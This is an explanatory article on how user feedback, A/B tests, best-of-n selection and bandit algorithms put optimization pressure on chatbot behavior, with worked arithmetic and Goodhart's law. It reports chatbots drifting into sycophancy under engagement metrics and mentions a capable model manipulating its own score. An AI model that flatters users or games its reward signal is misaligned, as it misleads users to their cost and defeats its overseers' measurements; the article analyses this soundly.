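# How deployment scale turns into optimization pressure on AI behavior

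## Feedback, proxies and Goodhart's law

Suppose a company tests two versions of its chatbot for a week, giving version A to half its users and version B to the other half. The people who get B press the thumbs-up button slightly more often, so the company keeps B and drops A. The chatbot now talks the way B does because of how users reacted, not because an engineer chose that style. Next month the company will test B against a newer version.

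AI companies routinely steer their products this way. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed 15 versions of the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta released eight of these after the public launch, and seven of the eight raised engagement in week-long tests, meaning how many people chatted and how much they chatted. More users give a company more reactions to steer by. Whether they also create a stronger push on the chatbot's behavior is a separate question, as is whether a stronger push is bad for users. Separating these questions requires a few definitions and a little arithmetic.

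### What users reward and what is good for them

A feedback event is one recorded user reaction, such as a thumbs-up, an accepted suggestion or a return visit. A proxy is the measured signal that the company optimizes, for example the share of answers that get a thumbs-up. Approval is what users' ratings and behavior reward, which the company would see if it could measure without random error. Benefit is what the AI is meant to serve, such as the user's real and lasting interest.

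Suppose people ask the chatbot about a plan to open a restaurant, and the plan runs out of cash in month four. The two candidates (a candidate is any version, prompt or response that selection can choose) are an answer that praises the idea and one that points out the cash problem. Suppose also that 70% of all users would give the praise a thumbs-up and 60% would give one to the criticism. Approval, the proxy, then favors the praise by ten points, even though the criticism is more beneficial because it might keep someone from losing their savings. But measured approval depends on which users happen to click. If the company has shown each answer to only ten people, it could easily count six thumbs-up for the praise and seven for the criticism, and keep the criticism. It would have made the right choice by luck, and more feedback would have led it to the worse one.

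Users describe something close to this. In posts gathered for *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), one person recalls being "deeply convinced" that a project would succeed and blames ChatGPT's sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests). But about 10% of the discussions in the study were positive about the flattery or related behavior.

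Posts like these are anecdotes, but *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled comparison. In the study, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or one that did not flatter, over eight turns. Those who got the sycophantic model judged themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the answers higher, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. A company that looked only at ratings and return visits would have kept the sycophantic model. The study measured intentions right after one chat, not what later happened to the relationships, so it shows that users can prefer a model that serves them worse, but not how much harm results.

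### Random error and bias

The proxy can differ from users' approval because of random error, and what users approve of can differ systematically from what benefits them. Collecting more feedback reduces the random error but not this bias.

In the restaurant example, with ten users per answer, the typical error in the measured difference is about 21 percentage points, twice the real difference of ten. With 10,000 users per answer, it is 0.7 points. The error falls with the square root of the number of events, so halving it takes four times as many. Adding users doesn't change the ten-point preference for praise, but it lets the company measure that preference clearly.

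Meta's system had both problems. To study random error, Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each response pair in a set, and trained a model to predict the judgments. When scored against one randomly chosen annotator, the model's accuracy was about 59% before training and between 59% and 60% after. On the pairs where all three annotators agreed, accuracy rose from 67% to about 71%, an improvement that the noise in single judgments had hidden.

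The bias came from when users clicked. They tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where "thank you" and "have a good night" are common, so a model trained to predict thumbs-up came to favor flattery. Nie and colleagues compare this with ChatGPT's sycophancy problem, which became notorious after an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model in April 2025. Users also tended to skip the button when the chatbot asked a clarifying question, which skewed the predictions toward long answers. Collecting more thumbs-up of the same kind would repeat the pattern. This counts as a bias of approval because approval here means what the clicks reward, not what users would endorse on reflection.

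*Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models optimized for well-being, argues that companies rarely measure long-term outcomes and struggle to turn them into training signals. Even a return visit is only another proxy for benefit, and a company can learn little from it about any one reply. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026), predictions of long-term return barely distinguished one candidate reply from another. Selecting on them gave a median advantage of 0.010, compared with 0.140 for a mix of more immediate signals. Optimizing that mix raised predicted retention, but optimizing user agreement alone achieved 95% of the same rise, which suggests that even a long-term engagement target can end up rewarding agreement.

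### Measuring the push

Optimization pressure is how far selection on a proxy moves a system's behavior from where it would otherwise be. One way to measure it is in standard deviations of the proxy score. For example, if a chatbot's ordinary answers average 60 points with a standard deviation of 10, and the selected answers average 80, the pressure is two standard deviations.

The other measure is KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which compares two probability distributions over responses. Take a response that the new system produces and ask how many times likelier it is under the new system than under the old one. Take the logarithm of that ratio, and average over everything the new system produces:

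KL(new ‖ old) = average of ln[ new(y) / old(y) ], with y drawn from the new system

With natural logarithms, KL divergence is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. If nothing has changed, every ratio is 1 and the divergence is zero. OpenAI's 2022 post *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives a simple case. If a company discards every answer outside some set, the divergence is minus the logarithm of the probability that an ordinary answer falls inside the set. Keeping only the top quarter of answers therefore gives a divergence of ln 4, or about 1.39 nats.

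The simplest form of selection is best-of-n, which draws n responses to the same prompt, scores them, and keeps the top one. The KL divergence of the selected responses from the model's original distribution has a short formula.

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This can be derived by ranking all possible responses by score and giving each a percentile u between 0 and 1. A single random draw is uniform over that range, so its density is 1. The best of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is therefore also the likelihood ratio between the two. The logarithm of this ratio is ln n + (n − 1)·ln u, and the average of ln u for the best draw is −1/n.

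For n = 4, the formula gives 1.386 − 0.75, or 0.64 nats. For n = 1,000, it gives 6.908 − 0.999, or 5.9 nats. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of four is about 1.0 standard deviation above the average, and the best of 1,000 is about 3.2 standard deviations above it.

| Candidates (n) | KL in nats | Gain in standard deviations | Ceiling, √(2·KL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
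| 4 | 0.64 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 4.3 | 4.5 |

Going from 4 candidates to 1,000 multiplies the work by 250 and the gain by about three. The last column comes from a bound proved in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026). When rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, no policy within K nats of the starting point can raise the average reward by more than σ√(2K). The same argument covers any normally distributed score, including a proxy. Best-of-n comes close to this bound.

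The formula gives an upper limit on the KL divergence, not always its exact value. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives a counterexample with only two possible answers, equally likely. However many times one draws, the most the system can do is always give the better answer, so the KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. The formula is nearly exact when the same response rarely comes up twice, as with most longer answers.

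KL divergence works well for comparing different amounts of optimization by one method, but poorly for comparing different methods, because it counts every change in behavior, including changes unrelated to the proxy. Suppose a chatbot opens 1% of its answers with "Certainly" and retraining makes it do so every time. That change alone adds ln 100, or 4.6 nats, of KL divergence, as much as picking the best of about 270 answers, and users may not care at all. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model step by step toward higher scores, used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement. The two methods looked much more alike when compared by proxy score gained, which is a reason to keep standard deviations as a second measure.

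Whether the pressure is good or bad depends on what the top-scoring answers have in common, which neither number measures. Suppose a quarter of a chatbot's answers flatter the user. If flattery is unrelated to the score, picking the highest-scoring of four answers leaves the share at 25%. If the flattering answers are exactly the top-scoring quarter, the share rises to 68%, the chance that at least one of the four flatters. The amount of selection is the same in both cases, but in the second it amplifies a bias already present in the scoring. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves the general result that selection amplifies a behavior when that behavior is overrepresented among high-scoring responses.

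### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it was meant to measure once people optimize for it. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) splits the law into four mechanisms, which often occur together.

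Regressional Goodhart happens because the measure equals the goal plus some noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for noise. If a company tests twenty equally good chatbot versions and ships the top scorer, it ships the one that had the luckiest test week. Gao and colleagues show that when the goal and the noise are normally distributed, the expected real gain is the measured gain times Var(goal) / (Var(goal) + Var(noise)). If the noise varies as much as the goal does, half the measured gain is real on average. This shortfall is disappointing but not dangerous, since the real benefit still rises with the measure, only more slowly. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional Goodhart the easiest kind to beat, because one can use Bayes' rule to discount the measured gain.

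"Noise" here means any difference between the measure and the goal, not just random error. It includes a stable preference among users for a cheerful tone that does them neither good nor harm. Collecting more feedback averages out random clicks but not this preference, so regressional Goodhart can persist even when the company measures approval perfectly.

In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the system into a range where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. Longer answers are better up to a point, but if the company keeps selecting for length, the answers become longer than users need. The twelfth version of Meta's chatbot looks like an example. Its answers scored higher than the previous version's on a model trained to predict preferences in 70.7% of comparisons on user traffic, well above the usual range, but engagement depth fell by 2.9% in the live test. Emoji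 use also rose sharply. Overoptimization is the range in which the proxy rises while the benefit falls, and ordinary regressional noise cannot produce it. The Meta result shows this only in part, because engagement is itself a proxy.

Causal Goodhart happens when someone changes a measure without changing what made it informative. Satisfied users come back on their own, so the company uses return visits to measure satisfaction. It then has the chatbot send reminders, and return visits go up while satisfaction stays the same.

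Adversarial Goodhart requires an adversary who has different goals and knows about the measure. For example, a seller might pay people to give a thumbs-up to every answer that recommends its product. The model itself could also be the adversary if it is capable enough to manipulate its own score. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their 2022 experiments were too weak to do this, and warned that their results might not carry over to stronger models.

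### From users to behavior

Users' reactions affect a chatbot's behavior in four main ways. In an A/B test, the company randomly assigns users to different versions, compares a metric and keeps the winner. A bandit algorithm keeps shifting traffic toward the options that have produced the most reward so far. In retraining on interaction logs, the company trains the next version on recorded conversations and users' reactions to them. With a reward model, the company trains a model on ratings to predict how highly a response would be rated, then optimizes the chatbot to maximize the predicted rating.

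A growing user base can act through any of these routes, but "more users" may refer to several quantities. The most obvious is the number of feedback events. More feedback reduces random error but does not add optimization pressure by itself, because a company could collect a billion ratings and never act on them. Aouad and colleagues therefore treat the number of comparisons and the KL budget as separate variables.

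Comparing more candidates adds optimization pressure, and a company can do this without adding users. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, the gain in predicted retention grew from 1.00 to 3.74 percentage points as the pool grew from 2 candidate replies to 64. This is a factor of 3.7, compared with about 4.2 expected for normally distributed scores. Extra users can make it practical to test many candidates on real people.

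Repeated update cycles can matter more than one large selection, because gains from one cycle carry over into the next. Picking the best of 60 candidates once improves the score by about 2.3 standard deviations. If a company instead splits the 60 candidates into 15 rounds of four, generating new variants of the last winner each time, the total gain is about 15 standard deviations, provided the variants spread as widely in every round. Real products will gain less than that, since variation runs out and scores have limits, but repeated rounds still gain more than a single one.

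With more users, a company can also tell more kinds of user apart. If a reliable comparison takes 10,000 people, a service with 10,000 users can learn only what its average user rewards. With ten million users, it could run the comparison separately in a thousand groups and give each group the version it likes best.

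## A/B testing: choosing between versions by their effect on users

Suppose a company has rewritten its chatbot's system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation) so that the chatbot asks more follow-up questions, and wants to A/B test the change. Software randomly assigns each user to the old or new prompt for a week. Because the assignment is random, the two groups are alike on average in every other way. If their behavior then differs by more than chance would explain, the prompt is the cause.

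The company picks its metric before the test starts, for example the share of users who come back within a week. If 50.0% of users with the old prompt return and 50.4% of users with the new one do, the estimated effect is 0.4 percentage points. The company compares this with the standard error, the typical size of the random error in the estimate. Then it either gives everyone the new prompt or drops it.

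Meta follows these steps for every update to its AI characters and for promising changes to the way it trains them. Nie and colleagues report two metrics for each test, both as a percentage change from the control group, the users who keep the current version. Breadth reflects how many users engage on an average day. Depth is how much people engage, counting only those who engage at all. Depth alone could be misleading, because a version that drove away casual users would raise the average among those who stayed while lowering breadth.

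In September 2025 OpenAI bought Statsig, which makes software for A/B tests, and put Statsig's head in charge of the technology behind OpenAI's applications (OpenAI, *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig*, 2025). In a testimonial on Statsig's website, a head of data engineering at OpenAI mentions "hundreds of experiments across hundreds of millions of users."

### How many users a test needs

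Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, give the usual rule for the number of users in each arm, an arm being one of the groups that the test compares:

n = 16 × variance / (difference)²

The variance measures how much the metric varies from user to user, and the difference is the smallest effect the company wants to be able to detect. The 16 comes from two conventions. Companies usually call a result statistically significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens 5% of the time when the versions are equally good. They also want an 80% chance of getting a significant result when the effect is real, which requires a true effect of 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. The squared standard error of a difference between two averages is 2 × variance / n, so n must be 2 × 2.8², or about 16, times variance / difference².

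A yes/no metric with a rate of p has a variance of p(1 − p). If half of all users return each week, the variance is 0.25, and the rule becomes 4 / (difference)². Detecting a change of one percentage point then takes 40,000 users per arm. A change of 0.1 points takes 4 million, and a change of 0.01 points takes 400 million, so only a handful of services in the world could run that last test.

Large services do select on effects of this size. *SWIM* (2026) describes a new method for ordering videos on Kuaishou, a Chinese video app with more than 400 million daily users. In a seven-day test on 5% of the app's traffic, the method raised a measure of retention by 0.048%. Even with so many people, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.01% to 0.09%, which barely excludes zero. *SERM* (2026) reports that a search system based on a language model raised 14-day retention by 0.036%. A company with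 a hundred thousand users could have made the same improvements without detecting them.

The n in the rule counts users, not feedback events. A company learns less from ten ratings by one person than from one rating by each of ten people, because one person's reactions tend to be similar. Zhou and colleagues give a small invented dataset in which each user has several sessions. Treating the sessions as independent gives a requirement of 1,440 sessions per arm, while the correct calculation gives about 3,990. In one of their real tests, data collection took four weeks instead of the planned one.

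A company can also choose a version without a statistically significant result. Feit and Berman (2019), in *Test & Roll*, argue that if switching costs nothing, the company should deploy whichever version did better, since picking the worse of two nearly equal versions does little harm. Suppose the new prompt does raise the return rate by 0.1 points. With 10,000 users per arm, the better prompt wins the test 56% of the time, barely better than chance. With a million users per arm it wins 92% of the time, and with 100 million it almost always wins. Selection therefore becomes more reliable as the number of users grows, and there is no sharp threshold below which it disappears.

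### What one test can gain

An A/B test, however precise, can only choose among the versions that someone has proposed. The economist Eduardo Azevedo and co-authors modeled this limit in 2020, and *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues, 2024) developed the model with data from Netflix.

In the model, each of a company's ideas has an unknown true effect on the metric. These effects are normally distributed with standard deviation τ and, in the simplest case, a mean of zero, so half the ideas help and half hurt. This is close to the situation for mature products, because their engineers have already made the obvious improvements. A test on n users measures an idea's effect with a random error with variance σ²/n, where σ is the standard deviation of the metric across users.

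After the test, the company's best guess of the true effect is the measured effect times τ²/(τ² + σ²/n). This factor is always positive, so the company should ship every idea with a positive result and drop the others. Before the test, nobody knows what the best guess will be, but its distribution is normal with mean zero and standard deviation τ/√(1 + σ²/(nτ²)). Dropping an idea gains nothing, so only the positive half of that distribution counts. Its contribution to the average is 0.4 standard deviations, which gives the formula:

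expected gain per test = 0.4 × τ / √(1 + σ²/(nτ²))

For the 50% return rate, σ is 0.5. Suppose a typical idea moves the rate by 0.1 percentage points, so τ is 0.001. Then even a perfect test gains only 0.04 percentage points on average. The table shows how much of this gain a company gets, first if it ships every idea with a positive result and then if it ships only those with a significant one.

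| Users who get the new version | Expected gain, in points | Share of the possible gain | Share if only significant results ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.008 | 20% | 3% |
| 100,000 | 0.021 | 53% | 14% |
| 1 million | 0.036 | 89% | 61% |
| 10 million | 0.039 | 99% | 94% |
| 100 million | 0.040 | over 99% | 99% |

These figures treat the old version's return rate as known, which is reasonable when nearly everyone else still uses it. If the control group is only as large as the test group, each group needs twice as many users for the same result.

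Going from 10,000 users to a million more than quadruples the gain, but another hundredfold increase adds only 12%. The company would do better to test bolder ideas. With a million users, doubling τ slightly more than doubles the expected gain, from 0.036 to 0.077 points, because larger effects are also easier to measure. Sudijono and colleagues found the same pattern with values estimated from Netflix's tests. Adding users brought rapidly diminishing returns, while adding ideas stayed worthwhile far beyond the number Netflix was testing.

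The last column shows why scale matters more to a cautious company. A small service that waits for statistically significant results can almost never choose a version. In one set of simulations by Sudijono and colleagues, requiring significance lost nearly 80% of the achievable gain. They concede that caution can make sense if launching an idea is expensive, although at Netflix the cost would have to equal about a year's work by several engineers.

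### More tests at once

A large user base adds more selection when the company divides it among many tests. A service with 100 million users gains 0.04 points on average if it tests one idea on all of them. If it instead tests a hundred ideas on a million users each, it gains 3.6 points in total, provided the ideas are compatible and their effects add up. Testing the same hundred ideas on ten times as many users would raise the total only to 3.9 points.

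*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. According to its survey, platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and over 100,000 experiments a year. Booking.com runs more than 25,000, Microsoft about 100,000 and Meta hundreds of thousands. Most tests in the industry last two weeks or less. The "hundreds" in the OpenAI testimonial would be few by comparison, but a single test of a new language model can change every conversation, while many tests at Booking.com or Microsoft presumably concern one button or page.

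A platform can also put the same person in several tests at once, for example one of the system prompt and one of the layout. Even without such overlap, a bigger service can run more tests, because the best size for each test grows more slowly than the user base. In Feit and Berman's model, the best size grows roughly with the square root of the population. If two versions typically differ by 0.1 points, a service with 100 million users should test each version on about 3.2 million people, and one with a billion users should test each on about 10.8 million. The larger service has ten times the users but needs only 3.4 times as many per test, so it can run about three times as many tests at the same time.

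This multiplication works for changes that a company can combine, but not for whole models, because a user who gets model B doesn't get model C. When only one version can win, testing more candidates tends to improve the best one, but each gets fewer users, which makes its measurement noisier. With τ and σ as before, a service that can test on 10 million users does best with about 30 candidates, and the winner is on average 0.15 points better than a typical candidate. With a billion users, the best number is about 1,000 and the average advantage is 0.29 points, so a hundred times as many users roughly doubles the gain from a single round of this kind.

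Good candidates can also run out. A language model can write thousands of variants of a system prompt in an afternoon, but if they behave nearly alike, τ is tiny and testing them yields almost no improvement.

### The winner's curse

In A/B testing, regressional Goodhart is called the winner's curse. The version that scored best was probably also lucky, so its measured lead is too large. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) point out in *Valuing Winners* that this happens even though each estimate on its own is right on average.

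In the model above, the curse shrinks as the number of users grows, because the expected real lift is the measured lift times τ²/(τ² + σ²/n). With 10,000 users this factor is 1/26, so a measured lift of 0.5 points means an expected real lift of only 0.02 points. With a million users the factor is 0.8, and with 100 million it is over 0.99, so the company barely needs to adjust the lift it measures.

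In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) tested corrections of this kind on 167 experiments that Meta had repeated with fresh samples. A uniform discount brought the first estimates about 12% closer to the repeats, while discounting extreme results less brought them 21% closer. The uniform discount had reduced the strongest winners too much, which suggests that a few ideas are much better than a normal distribution would predict. A platform that tests many ideas is more likely to find one of them.

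The winner's curse mostly leads a company to overestimate the effect of the winning version. If all the tests are the same size, discounting every estimate by the same factor leaves their order unchanged, so the same version wins. The loss from choosing the wrong version, which Berman and colleagues call regret, is a separate quantity. Both the overestimate and the regret shrink as the sample size grows.

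As in the restaurant example, a larger sample doesn't reduce a bias in the metric. If a version raises the return rate by 0.1 percentage points only because it flatters people, a company that tests each version on a million users will pick it 92% of the time, compared with 56% for a company that tests each on 10,000.

A larger sample can help a company notice that its metric is off, but it doesn't correct the metric. In *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, Chen (2026) studied tests that use an early signal, such as a website visit, to predict the effect on a later outcome, such as a purchase. In an email marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, the predicted effect was off by about 25%. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 7% of the time, and a statistical check detected the problem in just 11% of trials. In an advertising dataset with 14 million users, the check detected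 the same kind of problem, but the prediction error remained.

Sigerson and colleagues note that larger experiments can use metrics that respond more weakly to a change but track the real goal better. A small service may have to rely on clicks because they respond quickly, while a large one can wait for rarer, more meaningful signals, such as whether people cancel. But a large company could instead use its extra users to run more tests based on clicks.

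### One bit per decision

A launch decision is yes or no, so it carries at most one bit of information per proposed update. In the terms used earlier, keeping the better half of all candidates gives a KL divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, which is one bit. Training on conversation logs, by contrast, can use a signal from every conversation. A skeptic could conclude that A/B tests are too weak to shape a chatbot's behavior much.

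The objection is even stronger for small services, because a noisy test provides much less than a full bit. If the versions differ by 0.1 points and each is equally likely to be the better one, a test with 10,000 users per arm provides about 0.01 bits of information about which version is better. A million users per arm provide 0.6 bits. With 100 million, the answer is practically certain, so the company gets the full bit and more users can't add anything.

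But the bits accumulate over many tests, as gains do over repeated rounds of selection. A hundred perfectly precise tests of compatible changes would gain 40τ on average, compared with 2.5τ for picking the best of a hundred complete versions. The gains can't keep adding up indefinitely, since a thousand tests at 0.04 percentage points each would raise a 50% return rate to 90%, which is unrealistic for any product.

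The other weakness in the objection is that one bit measures the choice between two versions, not the difference between them. Engineers propose versions they expect to do well, rather than random small edits to a prompt that would each change the chatbot only a little. Meta trains its candidates on users' preferences before testing them, so a single yes can release weeks of optimization. The released model may be many nats away from the old one, even though the decision to release it took one bit.

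This also means that the A/B test wasn't responsible for the whole change. Candidates that have already been optimized in training are likely to succeed, so their success in a test provides little information. Seven of Meta's eight post-launch versions raised engagement, and a result that is positive seven times in eight carries only about 0.54 bits. Most of the optimization pressure came from training. The A/B test mainly screened the resulting versions, and it could catch only problems that its metrics measured. OpenAI's test of the April 2025 GPT-4o update, for instance, looked favorable despite the update's sycophancy.

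### Short tests and long-run effects

Most A/B tests end after a week or two, but companies care whether people will still be using the product in a year. A change could raise use in the first week and lower it later. The experts at the 2026 workshop largely agreed that such reversals are rare. They also thought that public accounts exaggerate them, since a reversal makes a better story than a test whose effect lasted.

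The best data on whether short A/B tests predict longer-term effects come from Netflix. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) analyzes 1,098 test arms from 200 tests of personalization algorithms. Predictions based on the first 14 days would have led to the same decision as the effect measured over 63 days in about 95% of cases, and would never have led to launching a version that turned out to be significantly harmful.

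The 95% figure somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because about 79% of the arms had no significant effect even after 63 days, and agreement is easier in those cases. Of the versions that qualified for launch on the two-week data, 79% also qualified at two months, but they made up only 65% of all the versions that qualified at two months. The two measurements also overlap, since the first 14 days make up more than a fifth of the 63-day average.

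Netflix would still gain from testing quickly. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the company would need about 53% more two-week tests to make up for the better versions it missed, while the shorter cycle could raise its testing capacity by as much as 300%. A company that wants the largest total gain therefore has a reason to run many short tests, even though each predicts long-run effects somewhat less accurately. This is sensible as long as the mistakes are mostly failures to spot better versions, as they were at Netflix.

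An effect's size changes over time more often than its direction does. Workshop participants said that when a social media platform changes its ranking, the effect on daily active users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If the effect approaches that final size exponentially, it is only about 15% of the way there after a week, and detecting it then takes over 40 times as many users as detecting the full effect. A very large service can therefore detect within a week an effect that a smaller service would need months to detect.

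The reversals that do occur are concentrated in a few areas. The workshop named aggressive attempts to make money from players of online games, certain pricing experiments and, most relevant here, changes to content quality. Facebook once took a random group of users and switched off several parts of its ranking formula that pushed down low-quality posts, including clickbait. After a month these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years they were less active than other users. YouTube saw the opposite pattern when it demoted videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in the comparison group.

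*Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues, 2023) describes one way a short-run gain can hide a long-run loss. Suppose 90% of a streaming service's subscribers would never think of canceling, and a new version gets them to watch ten more minutes a day. The other 10% are close to canceling, and they watch five minutes less. Average viewing rises by 8.5 minutes, but cancellations rise too. The average is misleading because it counts everyone's minutes equally, while only the minutes watched by subscribers close to canceling affect cancellations.

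Sigerson and colleagues say only that chatbots may have a similar problem when companies adjust the language model or its system prompt. Their evidence comes mainly from feeds, search engines, streaming and shopping, and they call systematic evidence scarce even there. Platforms tend to stop tests whose early results look bad, so the experiments that run for a year are not a representative sample.

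Flattery seems closer to clickbait than to the personalization algorithms in the Netflix study, because flattery and clickbait both make a product more appealing in the moment at the expense of its quality. A chatbot company should therefore be less reassured by the 95% figure than a streaming service can be. But many people use chatbots for work and may find out within days that an answer was wrong, so the loss would come sooner, perhaps during the test. Someone who gets flattering advice about a marriage or a business may not find out for years that it was bad.

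Chatbot companies will also find it harder to get the long-run evidence. Facebook could compare two versions of its ranking formula for two years. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (2026) notes that AI platforms for businesses often can't keep a control group on an old model, because maintaining it costs too much and users would have different products. When models change every few months, a company that did keep such a group would mostly learn that people prefer the newer model, and would learn little about any one trait such as flattery.

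Even a perfect two-year test would measure only what the platform wants in the long run, such as activity or retention, which can differ from what is good for users. Facebook's test showed that clickbait was a problem because people eventually used Facebook less. The participants in the study by Cheng, Lee and colleagues were more inclined to return to the sycophantic chatbot, although it had left them less willing to repair their relationships. If that inclination lasts, the sycophantic chatbot would score well in a longer test too.

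## Bandit algorithms: shifting traffic and learning what works on whom

A bandit algorithm moves traffic toward the better option while it is still learning which one that is, and it occasionally tries the others in case its estimate is wrong. Unlike an A/B test, it has no fixed split of users and no end date. The name comes from "one-armed bandit," slang for a slot machine. A gambler facing a row of machines with unknown payouts has to decide how many coins to spend on finding the best one.

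For a chatbot, the slot machines could be system prompts, styles of answer or whole models, and the payout could be a thumbs-up. Nobody has to approve the winner, which saves time but also removes the step where someone would look at what the winning version does.

### Thompson sampling with two prompts

Suppose 5.0% of answers get a thumbs-up under prompt A and 5.1% under prompt B, and the company doesn't know either rate. Thompson sampling, one of the oldest bandit algorithms, keeps two counts for each prompt: answers with a thumbs-up and answers without one. The counts define a probability distribution for the prompt's true rate:

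rate ~ Beta(1 + answers with a thumbs-up, 1 + answers without)

This distribution starts flat, with every rate from 0% to 100% equally plausible, and narrows around the measured rate as answers accumulate. For each new request, the algorithm draws one random rate from each prompt's distribution and uses the prompt with the higher draw. It then adds the user's reaction to that prompt's counts. A prompt's chance of getting the next request therefore equals the probability, given the data so far, that it is the better one.

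After 10,000 answers from each prompt, typical counts would be 500 thumbs-up for A and 510 for B. Each distribution has a standard deviation of about 0.22 percentage points, more than twice the real difference. The two therefore mostly overlap, and B's draw is higher 63% of the time.

| Answers so far from each prompt | B's share of the next requests |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 54% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 85% |
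| 767,000 | 99.8% |

The table is calculated as if the measured rates matched the true ones. In practice, A would be ahead about 37% of the time after 10,000 answers each, and in those cases the algorithm would send more traffic to A for a while. It would recover because B would keep getting some traffic.

### Regret

Regret is the reward a system loses because it didn't know the best option from the start. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) describes it as the gap between the algorithm's choices and those of an all-knowing benchmark, usually the best fixed option. In the example, each answer from prompt A earns 0.001 fewer thumbs-ups on average than an answer from the better prompt. Splitting a million answers evenly between the two prompts would therefore produce a regret of 500 thumbs-ups, out of roughly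 50,000 in all.

With an even split, regret grows in proportion to the number of answers. A good bandit algorithm does much better, because it uses A less and less. Suppose it already knows B's rate well. After n answers from A, the chance that A's random draw still beats B's falls roughly as exp(−n × difference² / (2 × variance)). Setting this equal to 1/T, where T is the total number of answers, shows how often A appears before it almost vanishes:

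answers from A ≈ (2 × variance / difference²) × ln T

The variance here is about 0.048, so this comes to 96,000 × ln T answers, and a regret of 96 × ln T thumbs-ups. Regret is logarithmic in the number of rounds for any fixed difference, and in the long run no algorithm that works reasonably well for all possible rates can beat this. Every tenfold increase in answers adds about 220 lost thumbs-ups, while an even split would lose ten times as many as before. (The formula overstates the loss over the first few million answers.)

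The logarithmic rate depends on the size of the difference between the prompts, which the company doesn't know in advance. A large difference leads to little regret because the algorithm detects it quickly, and a tiny one leads to little because using the wrong prompt hardly matters. Regret is greatest when the difference is just too small to detect in the time available. That difference shrinks as 1/√T, and making a mistake of that size up to T times adds up to a regret of about √T. In the worst case, a hundred times as many answers therefore means ten times as much total regret but only a tenth as much per answer.

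### What more users change

The usual sample-size rule for A/B tests requires about 767,000 answers per prompt to tell a 5.0% thumbs-up rate from a 5.1% one, or about 1.5 million ratings in all, counting answers without a thumbs-up as ratings. A service with a million ratings a day collects these in a day and a half, while one with 10,000 a day needs five months. A bandit takes somewhat longer to reach the same certainty because it collects less data on the weaker prompt, but by then it has moved most of the traffic to the stronger one.

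Both services end up at 5.1%. A bandit, like an A/B test, can only choose among the options it is given, and choosing between two provides at most one bit of selection.

But the larger service can move on to the next pair of prompts sooner. If its engineers kept writing new prompts that differed this little, it could settle about 240 comparisons a year, one after another, while the smaller service could settle two. The gains from these comparisons can add up, as they do over repeated rounds of A/B tests.

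How quickly a signal arrives also affects which proxy a company is likely to choose, because a bandit can only learn from reactions it has already received. A thumbs-up can arrive within seconds, but a service with a million requests a day makes 30 million choices before it learns whether a user is still around after 30 days. This delay favors immediate approval over slower signals that might track benefit better.

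### Choosing separately for each kind of request

A contextual bandit bases each choice on information about the request, the user or both, called the context. It might learn that people asking about code prefer a terse prompt and people asking about relationships prefer a warm one.

If a service picks one of ten options for everyone, that choice takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits to specify. If it picks separately for each of 1,000 contexts, the whole policy can hold about 3,300 bits. But a user who asks about code encounters only the choice for code, which is still 3.3 bits. The total describes how finely the company can tailor the service and doesn't show how far any one conversation has moved.

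Tailoring can still increase the reward. Suppose the ten options' average thumbs-up rates have a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and each option's effect also varies between contexts with the same standard deviation. Using the option with the highest average everywhere gains about 0.15 points over a typical option. Picking the best option for each context gains about 0.22 points, because the options differ more within a context than they do on average.

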